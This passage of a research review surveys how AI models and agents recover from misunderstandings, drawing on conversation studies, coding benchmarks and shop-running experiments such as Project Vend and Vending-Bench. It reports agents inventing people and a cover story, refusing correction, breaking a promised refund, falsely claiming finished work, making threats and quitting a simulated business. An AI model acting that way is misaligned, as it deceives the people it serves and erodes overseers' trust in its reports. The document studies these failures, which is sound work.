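| Starting again | 63.76 | 428.35 | 41.84 |

Starting again did very badly with planted errors, partly because the new attempt also had errors planted in it and often failed too. It also discarded everything except the fact that the first guess was wrong.

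### Results in free conversation

In the free conversations, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and also played the user, so the misreadings arose naturally. LOCI needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best rival, depending on the subject. Part of this gain comes from LOCI's option to drop updates without checking them, which the rivals that ranked updates didn't have. When LOCI also had to check every update, it still needed 35% to 50% fewer extra turns, which is a fairer measure of how well it finds the misread message. Compared with always checking, the full method used about seven fewer checks per conversation but had about three more questions and wrong guesses.

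A repeat with Qwen3-8B gave similar results. But both models are small, and more capable ones might misread less or recover better without help.

The researchers also had Llama rank the suspect updates itself. It needed 21.19 extra turns on average, compared with 12.47 for LOCI when both checked every update. They suggest keeping repair separate from the model that made the mistake, because the model may misjudge a message the same way twice. Llama's result is weak evidence for this advice, since they didn't test a stronger model, which might diagnose the failure correctly.

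A third experiment used 346 conversations about hotels, restaurants and attractions, again with planted errors. LOCI took 2.63 extra turns and starting again took 3.17, but always dropping the suspect updates took only 2.13. If the assistant can ask "Which area?" again and get a reliable answer, R is small and a check saves little.

### What LOCI needs in order to work

LOCI needs a finite list of candidates that includes the right one. An airline can list its flights, but nobody can list every email or program a user might want. The researchers suggest having a model generate candidates during the conversation, but they haven't tested this.

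The experiments also assume that every check gets a correct answer. Real users may misunderstand the question or answer carelessly, and the assistant may misread their answer. The user's goal must also stay the same. If the user changes a requirement, LOCI could mark an update that was right at the time as a mistake.

Finally, someone has to notice the failure. In the earlier team dinner example, the user never objects to the plan for ten people, so nothing would prompt LOCI to look for the mistake.

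### Inserting a recovery plan

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) developed ReIn, short for "reasoning inception", for customer-service agents whose instructions and training can't be changed. A second model reads each new message along with the conversation and a list of known problems. If it recognises one of these problems, it writes a short diagnosis and a recovery plan, and the software inserts both into the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. In one conversation, the inserted diagnosis was that the agent had picked a reservation from Los Angeles to Newark although the user had mentioned one for Atlanta.

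ReIn keeps the whole conversation and relies on the agent to follow the plan. This preserves details that a restart might lose, and it doesn't require a list of everything the user might want. But the agent's misreading also stays in the history, where it can still influence the agent.

The researchers tested ReIn on 588 openings of airline and shop conversations. In the ambiguous ones, the user makes an unclear request, the agent misunderstands it, and the user replies with something like "That's not what I meant." In the others, the user asks for something the service doesn't offer. Without ReIn, the agents succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous conversations and about 20% of the others. ReIn improved the results for every combination of models and did better than adding recovery instructions to the agent's own prompt. It also helped with two types of problem that weren't on the list.

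The near-zero baseline is misleading because success in an ambiguous conversation required the agent to give the user what they wanted and also file an internal report about the misunderstanding, a procedure its original instructions didn't describe. In one failed case, a user had asked both to keep a thermostat and to exchange it. Instead of filing a report, the agent asked what the user meant, which is a reasonable reply and possibly the best one.

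ReIn left most ambiguous requests unresolved in the one setting that the researchers ran repeatedly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 in both roles, it succeeded in 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of 27 airline conversations. The second model had flagged a problem in every one of these conversations, so a failure to notice that something was wrong doesn't explain the low success rates. All the test openings contained a problem, so the detection rates don't show how often ReIn would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

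The agent also followed the inserted plan only when the plan involved a tool. When the plan was to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", the success rate was 0%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches models to prioritize their main instructions over text from tools, since the inserted plan reaches the agent as text from a tool. The agents were Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

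### Starting afresh from a summary

A new conversation can keep what the user said in the old one. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) had the model rewrite all the user's messages as one request. A new copy of the model then answered that request without seeing the old conversation, and the user could continue from there.

ERGO measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over each reply. It restarts the conversation when this average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next. Because this doesn't depend on a complaint, it could catch a failure that the user hasn't noticed, although a model that is confidently wrong might not trigger it.

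The researchers used five of Laban and Hayashi's six split tasks. These are the average scores:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| One piece per message | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| One piece per message, then all of them repeated | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| One piece per message, with restarts | 71.8 | 75.6 |

The restarts can't explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 pieces, and a task had about six pieces, so at most about one conversation in eight included a restart. Even if every restart had turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, the average would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24. Khalid and colleagues took the other scores from Laban and Hayashi's study instead of rerunning those conversations, so differences between the two experiments may account for much of the gain.

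A test with Llama 3.1 8B, which restarted about once every five pieces, is better evidence. On software commands, restarting when uncertainty rose improved accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for restarting every five pieces and 4.5 for restarting at random, and it used fewer restarts than either. On database queries, restarting when uncertainty rose improved accuracy by 40.0 points, compared with 26.1 for the fixed schedule, but it used more than twice as many restarts. The timing of restarts seems to matter, though each test used only 50 questions.

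A restart, like any method that removes the assistant's replies, can lose a fact or draft that the user wants to keep. Rewriting can also lose details. Llama had trouble rewriting requests with large tables, and its score for describing tables fell slightly, from 13.3 to 12.3.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends restarting when corrections no longer change how the agent interprets the task. The new conversation should begin with the settled requirements and a list of open questions. The guide also warns that an inaccurate summary produces "a cleaner version of the same error". In the flight example, a summary that says "before 6 p.m." would lead the new copy back to flight A. In the dinner example, a summary of only the user's messages would leave out the guess of ten guests, but a summary of the whole conversation might present it as a requirement.

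Morosini and colleagues compared LOCI with a restart that kept only the rejected guess, but not with a restart from a summary, which would be a much stronger baseline because it keeps what the user has said.

### How often models repair a conversation unaided

In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which no outsider points out mistakes. Two copies of a model see the same room from different positions and can exchange messages for up to ten rounds. One of them has to answer a question about the room, such as how many shelves it contains. If both describe a white cabinet, they have to work out whether it is the same one.

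The researchers looked at conversations that had gone wrong and measured how many recovered. Pairs of people recovered 79.31% of the time, compared with 28.04% for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, the best model, and 7.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B. People also used about 200 words per conversation, less than half the models' average. They usually agreed on a few objects that both could see and then worked from those, while the Gemini models kept bringing up new objects.

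Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each conversation had gone wrong and, if so, whether it had recovered. It saw both images and the correct answer, and the researchers kept only the conversations on which two runs agreed. Its instructions linked failed repair to a wrong final answer, so the repair rate partly measures how good the pairs were at the task. People answered 95% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72%. The human repair rate probably comes from fewer than 60 conversations, since people gave only about 12 wrong answers in 250.

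Some failures had little to do with conversation. When one copy of Gemini 3 Flash saw both images and answered alone, it was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% when two copies had to talk. Even alone, the model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Sikarwar and colleagues read 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations and attributed 46% of the errors to problems in matching objects between the two views, such as treating two different objects as one. Neither copy could see the other's image, so they could discover such a mistake only by comparing descriptions in more detail.

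## Agents at work: an incomplete bug report and a shop run by a model

An agent acts on its assumptions, so a wrong one can lead to a faulty program or a wasted order. But its actions also produce evidence, such as a crash or a missing delivery, from which it can learn that something is wrong without the user complaining. Programming and shopkeeping differ greatly in how soon this evidence arrives and how clear it is.

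### A bug report with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested six models on 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. Software tests check whether an agent's changes solve the problem. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Complete:** The agent gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Incomplete:** The agent gets only a vague summary and can't ask questions. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution.
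- **Interactive:** The agent gets the same summary but can question a simulated user who has the full report. The prompt states that details are missing and tells the agent to ask, at most three times.

One summary mentioned only that a method failed with a certain kind of input. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method, and the simulated user answered `Header.fromstring`. Given another report, Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds and got the reply "I don't have that information."

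All six models solved more problems when they could ask questions, but fewer than with complete reports. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on complete reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. The share of the loss from incomplete reports that the models recovered is smaller than these figures. For example, an agent that solves 50% of complete reports, 30% of incomplete ones and 40% after asking reaches 80% of its full performance but recovers only half of the loss. The 89% is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives Sonnet 4's success rate with questions as 41.8%, while one of its tables implies about 62%.

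In a second test, the agents received either a complete or an incomplete report, and the prompt didn't reveal which. A neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one stressed that their success depended on asking. The table shows how often they asked, in percent:

| Model | Neutral: incomplete | Neutral: complete | Strong: incomplete | Strong: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
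| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Only Sonnet 4 both asked often about incomplete reports and rarely asked unnecessary questions. When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good at programming as Sonnet 4.

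An agent that doesn't ask may still find the missing detail in the code. The Sonnet models usually explored the project first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen, when forced to ask, immediately asked six and learned only slightly more than they did. The test counted only questions from the first three turns, so it would miss those from a model that explored for longer before asking.

The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, which more often include error messages or code. The summaries' vagueness should have made the gaps easier to notice, but a typical incomplete report may lower performance less than they did.

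### Newer agents and missing requirements

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether newer models ask questions when they should. Human experts put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that didn't give the time limit for "quick". Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks.

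The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database: all details | Database: can ask | Programming: all details | Programming: can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The drop overstates how often the models fail to ask about a gap, because a model has to ask about every gap to solve a task. If it asks about each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Given three attempts, it does so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on the database tasks. The researchers also kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve by guessing.

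Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A judge model found this in 45% of the failures it classified as problems of alignment with the task. The GPT models more often acted confidently on a wrong belief. Training helped, as it did with the maths problems. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps covered. The model's questions and results improved, and training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks.

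Agents do much better when someone tells them to settle the requirements first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, with partial credit, on questions about what the client wanted, so it had understood most of the requirements. Models that understood more also delivered more working software, but stronger models would probably do better at both anyway.

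Real requests also leave out things that a good programmer is expected to work out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 163 such requests with their original wording. One was about a program that removed spaces when importing TSV files, and it left out the requirement that imports of CSV files, a similar format, should keep working as before. Across three programming agents and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the average success rate was 31.5%. Missed requirements of this kind were the most common cause of failure and caused 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs to fail, depending on the setup. Asking the user isn't always the best remedy, because the existing code often contains the answer.

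### What tests catch and what they miss

Coding is a good setting for recovering from mistakes because an agent can run its code. If the agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops within seconds, usually with an error message that shows the line. If a change breaks something that used to work, an existing test may fail within minutes. The agent can then easily undo the change and try again.

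A misunderstanding of the request is harder to catch, because the agent may build it into its own tests. In the TSV example, an agent that changes both formats might write a test for TSV, see it pass and report that it has finished. It would have no sign that the CSV import is now wrong unless the project already had a test for that.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often current agents recover from mistakes that their own tests miss. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

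When the code beneath a request was sound, the agents completed about 95% of requests. At that rate, the compounding formula predicts that 36% of the chains would be flawless, and on average 39% were. Another 12% contained a mistake along the way but passed every test at the end, so the agents completed 51% of the chains in all. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Failing tests repaired, no message | Failing tests repaired, after a message |
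|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 30.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 37.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 15.7 | 49.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 7.9 | 28.0 |

The last two columns cover tests that had just begun to fail. In the first, the agent went on to the next request. In the second, it first received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. The message raised the repair rate for every model, even though it didn't identify the mistake. Starting again without the message didn't help. Over the whole chain, agents without a message eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests.

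Mistakes also made later work harder. A request was about twice as likely to fail after an unnoticed mistake. Some of those requests were more difficult to begin with, so Cuadron and Gupta also had agents attempt them starting from the developers' correct code. The agents then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

The low repair rates are consistent with current agents often finishing software tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a day or more. During such a task, an agent can fix the many errors that produce an error message before it submits its work, and the hidden tests count only the mistakes that remain. The agents were also working on a new request and had no reason to suspect the old one, so the figures without a message show how rarely they find a mistake on their own rather than how well they repair one they know about.

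GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message that rejected the work without details, and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rejections without details. With one message after each failed request, agents completed 59% of chains, compared with 51% without one. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

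When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work was wrong, about 98% of the needless repair attempts left it working. In the 2023 experiments on self-correction, by contrast, models often changed right answers to wrong ones when they reviewed them. The difference may be partly because a coding agent can run its program again before changing it, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are also much newer than the models in the 2023 experiments.

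Another model is a poor substitute for the outside check. Ten models judged whether finished code was correct, and were right only 53% of the time. The Claude models accepted most of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. The test was hard because all the wrong code came from agents that had considered it finished. Some agents also don't use the evidence they have. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, some claimed to have completed work although their own records contradicted this.

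### Claude runs an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesalers.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius didn't withdraw the claim and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

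The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius stopped claiming to be human after using the date, 1 April, to explain the claim. Its notes describe a meeting in which security staff said that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. This meeting never happened either. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

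Claudius's behaviour recovered, but it explained away its earlier false claims with another invented story instead of admitting that it had made them up. This resembles the false justifications in the snowballing experiments, though it is a single episode, and Anthropic doesn't know what started it or why it ended. Parts of the setup were also misleading. For example, Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack.

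Other mistakes were less strange but also hard to correct. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had invented. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all of its customers were Anthropic employees. When one employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. In a single conversation, that would have looked like a successful correction, but within days Claudius was offering the codes again.

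### Checks before prices and promises

A second report from December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare.

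Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most useful changes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models, tools and instructions also changed, and employees had grown tired of asking for bargains.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both agents were ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions months in advance, but cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to the post.

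Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* later tried to mislead the agent. According to Futurism, their shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Better routines for ordinary business evidently didn't protect the agent from customers who gave it false information.

### The order that hadn't arrived

Before the office shop, Andon Labs built a simulated one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model ordered goods by email and told a second agent to put them in the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

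Most of the serious failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier confirms an order and gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the model assumes the goods have arrived and sends the second agent to stock the machine. The goods may not arrive until later in the day, so the second agent reports that they aren't available. The model often then looks for a bigger problem and starts trying to solve it, when it could wait for the delivery email or check again in the evening.

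In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. It also misremembered the condition for ending the simulation as ten days without sales, when it was actually ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. The fee was still being charged, which should have shown that the business was open, but Claude took it as evidence of theft and tried to report it to the FBI. It refused to continue even though it still had most of its money.

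Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats, at one point giving the supplier one second to respond, although the goods had arrived long before.

Some runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and produced little of use for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old delivery email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

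Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales stopped (the correlation was 0.167 across nine models). On average, Claude's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up. A full memory is therefore a poor explanation for the breakdowns, though the model's own mistaken messages may have helped prolong them.

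### Newer models over a simulated year

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version of the benchmark, a year-long simulation that includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182 working alone, and that it finished a contest between models with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly presents the $11,182 as the contest result.

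Newer models can evidently keep a business going for a simulated year, which the models of early 2025 could not do reliably. But Opus 5's balance is only 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having a person run the simulation.

A bank balance also can't show whether a model noticed its mistakes. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then decided to keep the money because "every dollar matters". A benchmark of recovery would count that broken promise as a failure, but here it raised the model's final balance.

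### Evidence that an agent can use

The simulated shop shows that fast feedback is not enough. The models learned at once that the goods weren't available, but not whether the delivery was late, the order was lost or the supplier was dishonest. A program's error message comes just as fast but often points to the faulty line. The delivery email would have settled the matter a few hours later, but by then some models had already chosen an explanation and were interpreting everything else, including the $2 fee, in light of it.

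Claudius rejected the correction about Sarah, even though it was quick and clear and came from someone who worked at the company. The agents in the onion case accepted a correction immediately, but they were newer models and had not yet signed anything. A claim about the law is also easier to look up than a claim about who took part in a conversation.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in programming than in a shop. A coding agent can rerun a test as often as needed and restore the old version if a repair fails. Claudius couldn't get back the money it lost by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Checking before acting is therefore more useful in a shop, which fits Anthropic's experience with compulsory price checks. In programming, checking after each request can still be soon enough if the agent does it before building on the mistake in the next request.

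The comparison is rough because the most detailed accounts of shop failures involve models from early 2025, while the best measurements of coding agents come from late 2026. A fairer test would run one current model in the same simulated shop several times, changing only when the delivery message arrives and how clearly it explains the delay.
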